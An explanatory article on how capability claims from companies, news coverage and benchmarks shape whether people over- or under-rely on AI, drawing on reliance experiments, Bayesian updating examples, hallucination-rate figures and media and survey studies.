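# How public claims about AI capability affect how much people rely on AI

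## What calibrated reliance means and how it is measured

Reliance on artificial intelligence (AI) is the degree to which people act on an AI system's output. It depends partly on the expectations they bring to the system, which most users have begun to form before their first question, from advertisements, news reports, films, colleagues or the product's opening screen. Researchers in psychology, human-computer interaction and human factors (the study of how people work with machines) investigate whether people who have heard that a system is brilliant, or useless, then accept its answers too readily or too seldom.

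A *capability narrative* is a public account of what AI can do. It may come from a company, the press, fiction or other users, and it may be true, false or selective. A narrative *oversells* a system if it describes the system as more capable than it is, and *undersells* it if it describes the system as less capable. People use these narratives and their own experience with a system to form a *mental model*, a working picture of what the system can do, how it works and where it fails.

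Definitions of *trust* and *reliance* usually start from a 2004 account of trust in automation by the human-factors researchers John Lee and Katrina See, who treated trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance but does not fully determine it, according to the summary in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026). Definitions of trust vary a little. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes it as an attitude towards an agent under uncertainty, while *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes it as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire and reliance by recording whether people accept or act on the output. People can rely on a system for reasons other than trust. Someone in a hurry may follow a system they distrust, and Warren, Shklovski and colleagues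 (2026) note in *Show me the evidence* that people may also defer to a system to escape responsibility for a decision.

*Over-reliance* means accepting output that is wrong, and *under-reliance* means rejecting output that is right. *Calibrated reliance* means accepting output when it is likely to be right, and checking or rejecting it when it is not. A well-calibrated user will still accept some wrong answers that looked sound and reject some right ones that looked doubtful. Such a user is distinguished by *discrimination*, the difference between how often they accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

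### Three users of the same system

Suppose an AI answers 100 questions, each with two options, and gets 70 right. A user who rejects the AI's answer ends up with the other option, which is right exactly when the AI is wrong.

| User | Right answers accepted (of 70) | Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | Discrimination | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 (86%) | 24 (80%) | 6 points | 66 |
| B | 63 (90%) | 9 (30%) | 60 points | 84 |
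| C | 35 (50%) | 15 (50%) | 0 points | 50 |
| Accepts everything | 70 (100%) | 30 (100%) | 0 points | 70 |

User A over-relies heavily, but trusting the AI less would not necessarily help. User C accepts only half of the answers and scores no better than chance. User B accepts fewer answers than A (72 against 84) and scores higher because B is better at choosing which ones to reject. A rejects few answers and chooses them so poorly that accepting everything would have raised A's score by four points.

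The arithmetic generalises. If the AI is right with probability *p*, and the user accepts a share *h* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, the expected score out of 100 is

100 × [*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)].

When *p* is 0.7, cutting both acceptance rates by ten percentage points loses seven right answers per 100 and avoids three wrong ones, a net loss of four. An intervention improves the final score here only if it lowers acceptance of wrong answers by more than seven-thirds as much as it lowers acceptance of right ones. A warning that cut acceptance of wrong answers by 20 points and of right answers by 10 would improve discrimination but lower the final score by one point. A study therefore needs to report both acceptance rates, since neither the final score nor the discrimination figure can replace the other.

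This scoring treats the two errors as equally bad, but one is often worse than the other. If accepting a wrong dosage does ten times the harm of rejecting a right one, being cautious about every answer is sensible even though it lowers the score. The example also leaves out checking, which takes time but can help a user who cannot tell good answers from bad by looking at them.

### The advice-taking experiment

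In the standard experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice, and answers again. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hypothetical study in which 200 people predict whether defendants will be re-arrested. Each person judges 20 profiles alone, then the same 20 with the AI's predictions.

The first answer is there to separate influence from coincidence. If a participant had already chosen what the AI recommends, their final agreement says nothing about reliance, so the informative cases are those where the two differ. On a two-option question exactly one of them is then right, which leaves four possible outcomes:

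- The AI is right and the participant switches to its answer, correcting a mistake.
- The AI is right and the participant stays put, which is under-reliance.
- The AI is wrong and the participant switches, which is over-reliance.
- The AI is wrong and the participant stays put, keeping a right answer.

Experimenters also choose whether to give *ground-truth feedback*, which means telling participants the correct answer after they decide. Without it, participants can judge the AI only against what they already know, which is one reason a false impression of the AI can persist.

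Making people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice is a known remedy for over-reliance, called cognitive forcing. A study that does this may therefore find less over-reliance than the same people would show at home, where they ask the AI first. Many experiments avoid this problem by showing the advice from the start and recording a single decision, but researchers then cannot distinguish participants whom the AI persuaded from those who would have agreed anyway.

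Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, used the single-decision version. They asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Some participants saw only the AI's overall verdict, while others also saw explanations, separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, or both. Participants who saw everything accepted right advice more often than those who saw only the overall verdict (77.4% compared with 67.8%), but they rejected wrong advice less often (35.4% compared with 43.8%). Their final accuracy was higher, at 66.9% compared with 61.8%.

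Accuracy rose mostly because people agreed more often with the AI, which was usually right, and not because their judgement improved. The gap between their acceptance rates for correct and incorrect verdicts barely changed, from about 12 points to about 13. Accepting every verdict without reading it would have raised their accuracy further, to 75%. Mishra and colleagues report this breakdown themselves, but their main measure, "appropriate reliance", is the share of final decisions that are correct. Readers therefore have to check what each paper means by that phrase.

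All of these measures need a known right answer. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that appropriate reliance is difficult to define and score when people look for health information, and moral or personal advice may have no single correct answer. Logs of real conversations record what users typed next, but seldom what they believed or did afterwards.

### Relying too much, or on the wrong answers

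Guo and colleagues object to measuring over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. If a person follows advice that has a 90% chance of being right and it turns out wrong, the case is counted as over-reliance, even though following the advice was the best available choice. They also note a contradiction in published results. When a human with an AI does better than the human alone but worse than the AI alone, the human seems to be relying too little on the AI, yet by this measure most of the lost performance often comes from accepting wrong advice.

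Their alternative comes from statistical decision theory. It starts with the *reliance level*, the probability that a person goes with the AI's recommendation given that it differs from their own. It then compares the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and chooses, case by case, between the human's first answer and the AI's. Four scores follow:

- The baseline, *R*₀, is the better of two blanket policies: always follow the AI, or always follow the human.
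- The benchmark, *R*, is what the ideal decision-maker would score.
- The constrained benchmark, *R*ᵐ, is what the ideal decision-maker would score if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person did.
- The observed score, *B*, is what the real person achieved.

The difference Δ = *R* − *R*₀ is the most that combining human and AI could add. *Reliance loss*, (*R* − *R*ᵐ)/Δ, is the share of Δ lost by following the AI too often or too rarely overall. *Discrimination loss*, (*R*ᵐ − *B*)/Δ, is the share lost by following it in the wrong cases.

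For example, suppose the same AI is right on 70 of 100 questions, and a person's first answer differs from the AI's on 40 of the 100. The AI is right on 25 of those 40 and the person on the other 15. They agree on the remaining 60 and are both right on 45 of them. Always following the AI scores 70, which is the baseline. If the questions contain enough information for an ideal reasoner to settle every disagreement, which is a generous assumption, the benchmark is 85 and Δ is 15.

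Two people, Dana and Eli, can both score 75 for different reasons. Dana follows the AI on 25 of the 40 disagreements, which is the ideal number, but the AI is wrong on five of those 25. Dana's reliance loss is zero and discrimination loss is 10/15, or two-thirds. Eli follows the AI on only 15 disagreements, and it is right on all 15. Eli's discrimination loss is zero and reliance loss is two-thirds. Eli needs to hear that the AI is better than it seems, but telling Dana how accurate the AI is would do nothing.

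Guo and colleagues similarly conclude that people with a wrong belief about how often the AI is right may benefit from seeing its measured accuracy, while those who are right about its accuracy but still choose badly which answers to accept may need stronger incentives, clearer information or a prompt to think first. *Onboarding*, meaning instruction or practice before someone starts using a system, could in principle help with either problem, depending on what it teaches. A capability narrative mostly affects beliefs about accuracy. Hearing "This system is excellent" can raise or lower someone's overall willingness to accept answers, but it doesn't help them tell good answers from bad ones.

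The method assumes that people form their own prediction before consulting the AI, but many users ask because they have no answer of their own. The benchmark also depends on how much a perfect reasoner could learn from the available information, which is much easier to specify in a laboratory task than in an office. Most experiments on capability narratives report simpler measures. If they give acceptance rates separately for right and wrong answers, readers can at least calculate discrimination.

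### Why trust ratings are a weak substitute

Questionnaires are cheap, and much research on public claims about AI measures only how much people say they trust it. Interpreting that research therefore depends on how well these ratings predict behaviour.

Warren and colleagues measured both trust and reliance. They gave 208 online participants eight factual claims each, with an AI verdict that was wrong half the time. Participants could use the verdict or choose to do more research, and afterwards they filled in a trust questionnaire. They used the verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The correlation between trust and following the AI was 0.43, so differences in trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in how often people followed it. Because participants filled in the questionnaire last, some of the correlation may reflect how the task affected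 their reported trust.

Even the 0.43 correlation between trust and reliance is uncertain, because the paper also reports a negative correlation within each of its three experimental groups (−0.35, −0.17 and −0.35). The groups barely differed in average trust or average reliance, so combining them should not produce a clearly positive correlation. An error in sign or coding seems the most likely explanation. Other evidence still supports the finding that trust and reliance are loosely related.

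Some of that support comes from *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, where ratings mostly tracked reliance, but with exceptions. In one experiment, participants rated an unhelpful assistant 2.5 out of 7 for reliability and still followed its advice on 61% of the final trials. When participants received no feedback, their ratings still tracked the quality of the advice somewhat, but their reliance did not. Earlier work cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* found that a task's complexity and uncertainty changed how much people relied on an AI, but not how much they trusted it.

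In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of experiments on AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin conclude that other self-reports, such as satisfaction and stated confidence, are also not sufficient proxies for appropriate reliance. In one search experiment they describe, participants found the AI tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions. They also distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it and relying on it, and find that nearly all studies measure reliance but few directly measure scepticism or checking.

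Trust ratings also have a more basic problem that better questionnaires would not fix. Each rating is one number for a whole system, whereas calibration concerns how a user's reliance differs from one answer to the next. Users A and B in the table could sincerely give the same rating. So evidence that an advertisement raised trust does not show that it made anyone accept more wrong answers, nor does evidence that a warning lowered trust show that it made anyone more discerning.

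### How a true claim can mislead

Even true claims about AI capability can disturb calibration. AI systems have proved famous theorems that mathematicians had long left open, and companies advertise these results. On its launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI says the model helped solve long-open problems in mathematics and scored 98% on tier 4 of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics. A reader might assume that such a model will surely get a date right, or at least admit to not knowing it, because they would expect this of a person who could solve an open problem.

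That inference is unsafe with language models because they can *hallucinate*, producing plausible output that is false or unsupported by its source. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures one form of this with 3,000 private factual questions, which models answer without tools such as web search (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses, instead of admitting that it does not know, when it cannot answer correctly. In November 2026 the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, a successor to the model on that launch page, was 59% at its highest effort setting (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The October figures were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

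One model can answer more questions correctly than another and also give more wrong answers, because it guesses more often. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports accuracy and hallucination rates for two models on an earlier version of the questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly and had a hallucination rate of 51%, so out of 100 questions it got 63 right, got about 19 wrong and admitted ignorance on 18. Argon answered 50% correctly with a hallucination rate of 15%, or 50 right answers, seven or eight wrong ones and about 42 admissions. Roughly one in four of the answers Astra gives is wrong, against about one in eight for Argon. Because Astra admits ignorance less often, its users have to do more to separate right answers from wrong ones, and, as Blanchard and colleagues observe, right and hallucinated answers can be equally fluent and confident.

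A model that is strong in one area can also be weak in areas unrelated to factual knowledge. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judged that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one reviewer's opinion, but it describes the kind of unevenness that a list of successes leaves out.

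The hallucination figures are also public claims about capability, and they can lead people to rely on AI too little. Someone who reads that a leading model "hallucinates 59% of the time" may conclude that most of its output is false and start rejecting good answers. The 59% is a share of only the questions the model failed to get right, on a deliberately difficult test, without the search tools that many products provide. On the same test, GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second of all models for factual accuracy. The rates also depend on the questions. Argon's was 15% in September and 4% in October, after Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that had become too easy or public, added new ones and revised faulty ones. Rates also change quickly from model to model. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put GPT-6 Astra at 51%, compared with 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, so a user who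 judged the newer model by an accurate picture of the older one would have been too suspicious of it.

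## Why a false impression of an AI system can survive use

People can keep believing an advertisement that exaggerates what an AI can do, even after they have used the AI. Every wrong answer is evidence against the claim, but users may not notice the error or may not draw a sensible conclusion from it. People who have dismissed an AI as incapable may not use it enough to find out that they were wrong.

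### Updating a belief one answer at a time

Suppose a company tells a user that its AI is 95% accurate, when it is really right 70% of the time. The user is right 75% of the time working alone, so they would do better without it. Suppose also that they give the claim as much weight as if they had already watched the AI get 19 questions right and one wrong. After each new answer, they update their estimate of the AI's accuracy to the share of answers it has got right so far, including those first 20. This is Bayesian updating with a Beta distribution, and the starting belief is called a *prior*. The user relies on the AI as long as the estimate is above 75%.

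If the user finds out afterwards whether each answer was right, *n* answers add 0.7*n* successes on average, and the estimate becomes

(19 + 0.7*n*) / (20 + *n*).

After *n* answers, the user's estimate of the system's accuracy is below 0.75 only when 19 + 0.7*n* < 15 + 0.75*n*, which simplifies to *n* > 80. The user therefore needs more than 80 answers to discover that they are better off alone, and makes about four extra mistakes in the meantime.

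Now suppose the user misses half of the AI's errors and counts them as correct. Out of 100 answers, 70 are right and another 15 seem right, so the AI appears to be 85% accurate. The estimate becomes

(19 + 0.85*n*) / (20 + *n*),

which starts at 95% and approaches 85% from above. It never reaches 75%, so the user relies on the AI indefinitely and makes five extra mistakes in every 100 questions.

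| Answers seen | Estimate if the user notices every error | Estimate if the user misses half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 82.5% | 90% |
| 80 | 75% | 87% |
| 200 | 72.3% | 85.9% |
| 1,000 | 70.5% | 85.2% |

These are averages, so some users who notice every error would by chance give up well before 80 answers, and others well after. Fewer than one in 100 of those who miss half the errors would ever meet a run of failures bad enough to bring their estimate below 75%.

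The delay is proportional to the weight the user gives the claim. Someone who gives it the weight of 200 answers needs to see more than 800 answers before changing their mind, compared with more than eight for someone who gives it the weight of two. Missed errors are worse because they can prevent correction altogether. If the user misses a share *u* of the errors, the AI appears to be right 0.7 + 0.3*u* of the time, which reaches 75% when *u* is one-sixth. A user who misses just over one error in six will therefore keep relying on the AI permanently.

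In the long run, the original claim hardly affects the user's estimate. If a user started with the true figure of 70%, also gave it the weight of 20 answers, and missed half of the errors, their estimate would pass 75% after about ten answers. But that user would probably not see those answers, because someone who believes the AI is worse than they are has little reason to use it. The false claim gets people to start using the AI, and they keep using it because they miss some of its errors.

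Underselling can last even longer than overselling, because it can persist through disuse alone, without users having to miss any errors. Suppose a user has heard that an AI is right half the time, when it is actually right 90% of the time. With the same weight on the claim, 34 checked answers would be enough to show them that it beats their own 75%, but they won't see those answers if they never ask. Gans (2026) calls this an "abstention trap" in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. In that economic model, people learn only about the kinds of task they hand over, so an improvement on tasks they have learned to avoid can go undiscovered forever.

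### How realistic the updating model is

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, tested a model of this kind on 39 people who rated their trust after each of 100 trials with simulated surveillance drones. It predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was better than two earlier models. The model did not fit some people whose trust swung widely, or four who reported almost no trust throughout.

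For most participants, a failure changed trust more than a success did. If the user in the example gives each noticed failure twice the weight of a success, and notices every failure, they abandon the AI after about 15 answers instead of 80. If they miss half of the errors, their estimate now settles at 74%, just below the 75% they achieve alone, so they still stop using the AI, but only after more than 320 answers. With the same weighting, a user who noticed every error would also estimate the accuracy of an 85% accurate AI at 74%, and would go back to working alone even though it is more accurate than they are.

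The more important assumption is that people miss errors or do not look for them. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for reviewing research literature, 22 of 63 participants said after a short session that they would accept the tool's summaries and reports without further checking. That is a stated intention, and people may be more careful with their own work. Behaviour in experiments fits the model better. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants' reliance began high and fell only when they received ground-truth feedback.

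People may check AI answers even less when they see others accepting them unchecked. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated users who could work alone, accept the AI's answer or verify it, and who learned the truth only by verifying. When users could see their neighbours accepting answers unchecked, and this made them more inclined to do the same, a measure of over-reliance rose from about 0.30 to 0.51. Biswas chose the rules and their strength, so the simulation shows that this could happen in an office, but not how often it does.

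### Disappointment and ratings

Consumer research approaches the problem through satisfaction. According to *expectation-disconfirmation theory*, people judge a product partly by comparing it with what they expected. Newcastle University's guide, which calls this expectation confirmation theory, describes four steps in which people form an expectation, use the product, find the expectation confirmed or disconfirmed, and adjust it. Richard Oliver set out the theory in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions* (1980) and found support for it in a two-stage field study of flu vaccination. In his model, satisfaction also affects people's later attitudes and intention to buy.

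If the theory holds for AI, use should lower the expectations of oversold users and raise those of undersold users, and disappointment should pull the oversold users' ratings down. It does not follow that oversold users will end up with the lower ratings, because expectations also have an effect of their own. A simplified version is

rating = *a* × *E* + *b* × (*P* − *E*),

where *E* is expected performance, *P* is perceived performance, and *a* and *b* are positive weights. This can be rewritten as (*a* − *b*) × *E* + *b* × *P*. If *b* is larger than *a*, a bigger promise lowers the final rating. If *a* is larger, the promise raises the rating even though the product fell short of it. In a 1988 laboratory experiment by Tse and Wilton, *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation*, expected performance, disconfirmation and perceived performance each influenced satisfaction. Promising little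 is not a safe strategy either, since, as TheorizeIt's *Expectation confirmation theory* points out, people who expected something bad and got it are unlikely to be satisfied.

Disappointment can correct an impression only if people notice the poor performance. Suppose an AI is advertised as 95% accurate but is right only 70% of the time. A user who misses half of its errors will think it is right 85% of the time, and may be only mildly disappointed. Another user, given the same claim about an AI that really is right 85% of the time, might be so disappointed that they abandon it, even though it would have improved on their own 75% accuracy. Overselling could then lead the first user to rely on AI too much and the second too little. The theory is mainly about whether people like a product and come back to it, so it does little to explain which answers they accept while using it.

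### What people infer from a success

Real systems, unlike the AI described so far, are more accurate on some questions than others, and an average can hide how often users run into the weak spots. Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between two metres and eight. The average span is five metres, but because a person crossing spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, the average weighted by distance walked is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that gives every topic equal weight can make an AI look more reliable than it is in use if most of what people ask is about topics the AI handles badly. Learning where the weak spots are takes many trials, and most users have to guess from a few examples.

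People seem to predict an AI system's performance roughly as they would another person's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this *human projection*. In 2023 they gave ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) 414 multiple-choice maths questions from school tests. It got 82% right and did about equally well on the questions people found easy and the ones they found hard. The researchers then paid 911 people for accurate predictions of ChatGPT's results, while another 222 predicted the results of a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest questions right and 65% of the hardest, so they overestimated it on easy questions and underestimated it on hard ones. Current models would get almost all of these questions right, but they are still uneven on other tasks, and the finding is about how people predict.

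Next, participants saw whether ChatGPT had answered one question correctly, then revised their prediction for a different one. A success on a hard question raised their confidence more than a success on an easy one, and a failure on an easy question lowered it more than a failure on a hard one. This fits the idea that people treat success on a hard task as a sign of general ability and conclude that the AI can handle easier tasks. The experiment did not test directly whether people draw that conclusion, because the prediction they revised was always about a hard question. Dreyfuss and Raux chose hard questions because confidence on easy ones was already close to 100%. They acknowledge that success on a hard question may have raised confidence more partly because that question resembled the one participants were predicting.

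In a 2024 experiment, 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a human or an AI, and saw each time whether their choice had succeeded. The AI solved 66% of all problems, while humans solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, so the best policy was to give only the hard problems to the AI. Participants then chose who should handle a final set. When the AI was a human-like assistant called Morgan, 34% gave it everything and 55% chose the best policy, compared with 15% and 73% when it was an anonymous "black box". In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer gave everything to the AI when it was the black box, but the best policy was no more common, apparently because many participants had misjudged which problems humans find hard.

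Projection can also cause under-reliance. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some failed answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually accurate. The answers were equally useless, but some were mistakes a person might make and others were bizarre. Asked which car seat to buy, for example, a chatbot might explain where to install one, or it might recommend baby food. Of the parents who saw the bizarre answers, 39% chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Later, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used the chatbot, but those percentages represent only about six and 15 people.

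People do not assume that an AI will succeed at every task because it succeeded at one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 responses across 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their prediction. Seeing an answer about a television sitcom, for example, did little to change how well they expected the model to do arithmetic. This weakens the worry that an AI's famous mathematical proof will make people trust the dates it gives, unless they see the two as related.

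People also misjudged models when the questions seemed related. After seeing Llama-2, an older Meta model, work out an economic quantity correctly, people became more confident that it could solve a basic arithmetic problem, which it then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also compared eight models on how well people's expectations would match the models' performance. GPT-4 came first when right and wrong answers mattered equally, but last when wrong answers mattered much more, because people would be too confident in it. GPT-4's last place is weak evidence against capable models, because the scores in that comparison ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 and came from a statistical model of how people generalise, not from people deciding what to delegate.

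*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people generalised more broadly, expecting an AI's abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they were not. The two results may be compatible, because someone who already expects an AI to be good at everything has little reason to revise that view after one more right answer. Projection also seems to extend beyond ability, since participants' predictions of GPT-4o's choices in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) were closer to human choices than to the model's actual choices.

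### When high expectations are reasonable

Someone can have a high opinion of an unfamiliar AI without being biased. If most of the systems they have used were right nine times out of ten, 90% is a sensible first guess about the next one's accuracy. That guess will make them rely too much on the occasional bad system, but it will be about right for the others. Even a well-calibrated user accepts some wrong answers, so accepting them does not prove bias.

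Reasonable beliefs can also take a long time to converge. Suppose two users see the same answers and notice every error, but one starts out expecting 95% of answers to be right and the other expects 50%. If each gives that starting belief as much weight as 20 answers, the gap between them after *n* answers is 45 × 20/(20 + *n*) percentage points, or nine points after 80 answers. So although *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) found a gap that narrowed with use but did not close, that pattern is not enough to show bias.

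Experiments could distinguish a reasonable prior from a bias. Researchers could tell participants that they had picked the description of the AI at random. A reasonable person would then ignore it, so any remaining effect would point to a bias. Researchers could also give the same ground-truth feedback to users who were told the AI was better than it is and users who were told it was worse. Reasonable users would give each visible error the same weight whatever they had been told, whereas biased users might dismiss errors that contradict the description as flukes. The feedback is essential because, without it, a reasonable person with a high prior would also tend to trust a doubtful answer. Making mistakes more consequential should help too, since a user with a reasonable prior would then check more often.

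Someone who projects, assuming that an AI struggles with the same things as people, should drop the assumption once the results contradict it. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, many participants still had the wrong policy after 60 results, and the number varied with whether the AI was called Morgan or a black box. The black-box label also lowered people's initial expectations, which could be a reasonable response to having less information, but the difference in blanket use remained after the researchers adjusted for those expectations. This suggests that the difference reflects more than a reasonable prior, although its size is uncertain because each group had fewer than 60 people.

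## Surveys and content analyses: what people are told and what they believe

The users in the updating model started from a claim that an AI was 95% accurate. Most people hear less exact claims, such as that AI has passed an exam, will replace lawyers or invents court cases. Researchers can use *content analysis*, which means coding a large set of texts by fixed rules, to find out which claims are common, and surveys to find out what people believe. Connecting the two is harder, because researchers seldom know which texts a survey respondent has seen.

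### Who describes AI in the news

Company claims often reach the public through journalists. In 2018, researchers at the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism found that nearly 60% of news articles about AI were prompted by an industry product, initiative or announcement. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, almost twice as many as academia, according to the institute's later article *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*.

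*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Barakat, a researcher at a public interest firm, found a stronger tilt in the *New York Times* from January to March 2024. Of the people quoted, 67% worked in commercial technology. The newspaper tended to call them "experts" on what a system could do, while it cast academics and campaigners as sceptics. The study covered one newspaper over three months, but journalists elsewhere have similar complaints. At a 2025 event that the institute summarised in *AI and the Future of News 2025*, the Paraguayan editor Jazmín Acuña said that most stories about AI in Latin America focus on products and capabilities.

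Counting the sources quoted in AI coverage shows whose account readers get, but not whether that account is wrong. A company's engineers usually know its system better than outsiders do, and some of them use interviews to warn about the system.

### How often the news reports limits

Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, examined 18,032 articles that 15 outlets published between 2022 and 2024. Of the 1,631 articles mainly about language models, 45.5% presented the technology as an agent that does things itself. Only 8.8% also described it as having a mind, for example by saying that it "thinks", and some of those were mocking it. They also identified 2,188 sentences with a language model as the grammatical subject, about 6% of which denied that the model had such an ability.

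That 6% is a poor guide to how often readers learn about limits, because a statement such as "ChatGPT made up three references" reports a serious limit without denying anything. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) applied a broader measure to science news in general. It used a language model to look for common themes and found some mention of caution, uncertainty or limitations in almost all the articles. It also found a theme of breakthrough or novelty in 87% of the positive articles, so readers may see both themes in the same article.

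To judge how much to rely on a system, readers need to know how often it is wrong and on what. An article can count as cautious in these analyses without including either.

### How the tone has changed

News coverage of AI has become more critical over the long run, though not everywhere. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites a study of the *New York Times* from 1986 to 2016 that found ethical concerns became more prominent in the later years. It also cites an analysis of Chinese state-aligned media that found almost no discussion of risk. *Framing artificial intelligence in Chilean digital press*, a study of 1,466 news items, found that the tone in Chile went from concern to optimism after the launch of ChatGPT.

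Differences between countries may reflect the general tone of their news more than their views of AI. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) compared 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 on other subjects, from 12 English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. Two language models classified each article's tone and extracted its moral, the lesson a reader would take from it. About 33% of North American articles on AI were negative, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. But North American articles on other subjects were even more negative, at 41%. North American articles about AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to carry a cautionary moral, but this gap shrank to five points after Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone.

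A report's tone is also separate from its claims about capability. A report that AI will soon replace accountants is bad news for accountants, but it implies that the software is very capable. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that when the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* discussed the impact of generative AI, they wrote most often about its effects on society and the economy. Negative coverage of these effects could lead readers to overestimate what a chatbot can do.

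### More sceptical coverage and rising trust

Public trust in AI has recently risen while press coverage has become more negative, according to CARMA, a media intelligence firm. Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* reports that the share of people who trust AI rose from 26% in 2025 to 30% in 2026. Over the same period, positive coverage fell from 57% to 47% and negative coverage rose from 13% to 28%. The 2026 figures come from 6,006 articles and a survey of 6,300 people. CARMA sells media monitoring and analysis to companies, so it benefits if they conclude that they cannot judge public opinion from headlines alone.

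A four-point rise is more than chance would usually produce in surveys of this size, but a change in the mix of countries or respondents could also produce it. Even if the rise is real, it does not show that people ignored the press. Coverage became less favourable, but positive articles still outnumbered negative ones by 47% to 28%. Someone who read a typical selection in 2026 would have seen more praise than criticism, and could reasonably have come to trust AI a little more.

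The balance of positive and negative coverage also depends on how researchers code it. A global study cited in *The guarded engagement loop* found that most headlines about AI were neutral, and that more of the rest were negative than positive. CARMA's articles came from 45 markets while its respondents came from 19 countries, so it is unclear whether the people whose trust rose had read the increasingly sceptical coverage.

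Many of them had probably used AI more. *Generative AI and news report 2025* (Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher, 2025) found that the share of people in six countries who had ever used a standalone generative AI tool rose from 40% to 61% in one year. Experience may have outweighed the news, as CARMA suggests, but its two sets of averages are not enough to test that.

In CARMA's survey, 59% of respondents said that companies exaggerate their use of AI, and 44% said they pay less attention to corporate messages that mention it. A claim about how much AI a company uses is different from a claim about how well the AI works, but someone who discounts the first may well discount the second.

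### Why users trust chatbots more than non-users do

The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026* draws on a YouGov survey of almost 100,000 people in 48 markets. Its chapter on chatbots, *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), reports that 44% of chatbot users trust the news they get from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users and 20% of all respondents. "Users" here must mean people who use chatbots for news, rather than for any purpose, because the three figures are consistent only if about one respondent in nine is a user. Weekly use for news rose from 7% to 10% in a year.

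For 1,000 typical respondents, the percentages work out roughly as follows.

| | Trust news from chatbots | Do not say they trust it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots for news | 48 | 62 | 110 |
| Do not | 151 | 739 | 890 |
| Total | 199 | 801 | 1,000 |

Users are more than twice as likely as non-users to trust chatbots (44% compared with 17%), and people who trust chatbots are about three times as likely to use them as people who don't (24% compared with 8%). Both comparisons come from the same table, and they don't show whether use builds trust or trust leads to use.

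Other explanations also fit. Young people and those who follow the news closely use chatbots for news more than others do, and their trust may differ for other reasons. Disappointed users also drop out. Someone who quit after catching a chatbot inventing a quotation now counts as a non-user, which raises average trust among the remaining users. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to survey the same people before and after they start using a chatbot, or give access to a randomly chosen group.

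Comparing countries does not show whether trust leads to use or use leads to trust. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that markets with more trust in chatbots use them much more. The R² is 0.81, meaning that differences in one account statistically for 81% of the differences in the other. In the UK, only 4% use chatbots for news and 6% trust them, according to Press Gazette. Distrust may be keeping people away, or inexperience may be keeping them distrustful, and the figures fit both explanations equally well. The first would resemble the abstention trap if British users would find the answers better than they expect.

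Press coverage has also understated how many chatbot news users say they click through to sources. The Decoder's summary puts the 44% of "active users" who trust AI news beside "only 4 percent" who regularly click through to original sources, which suggests that 96% of users rarely do. But the 4% is a share of all respondents in 27 markets, and only 9% of them use chatbots for news, so roughly four in ten users say that they always or often click through. People tend to overstate such habits, and a click does not prove that anyone compared the source with the answer. Those who do click through from a chatbot are more likely than search or social media users to say that they want to verify the information.

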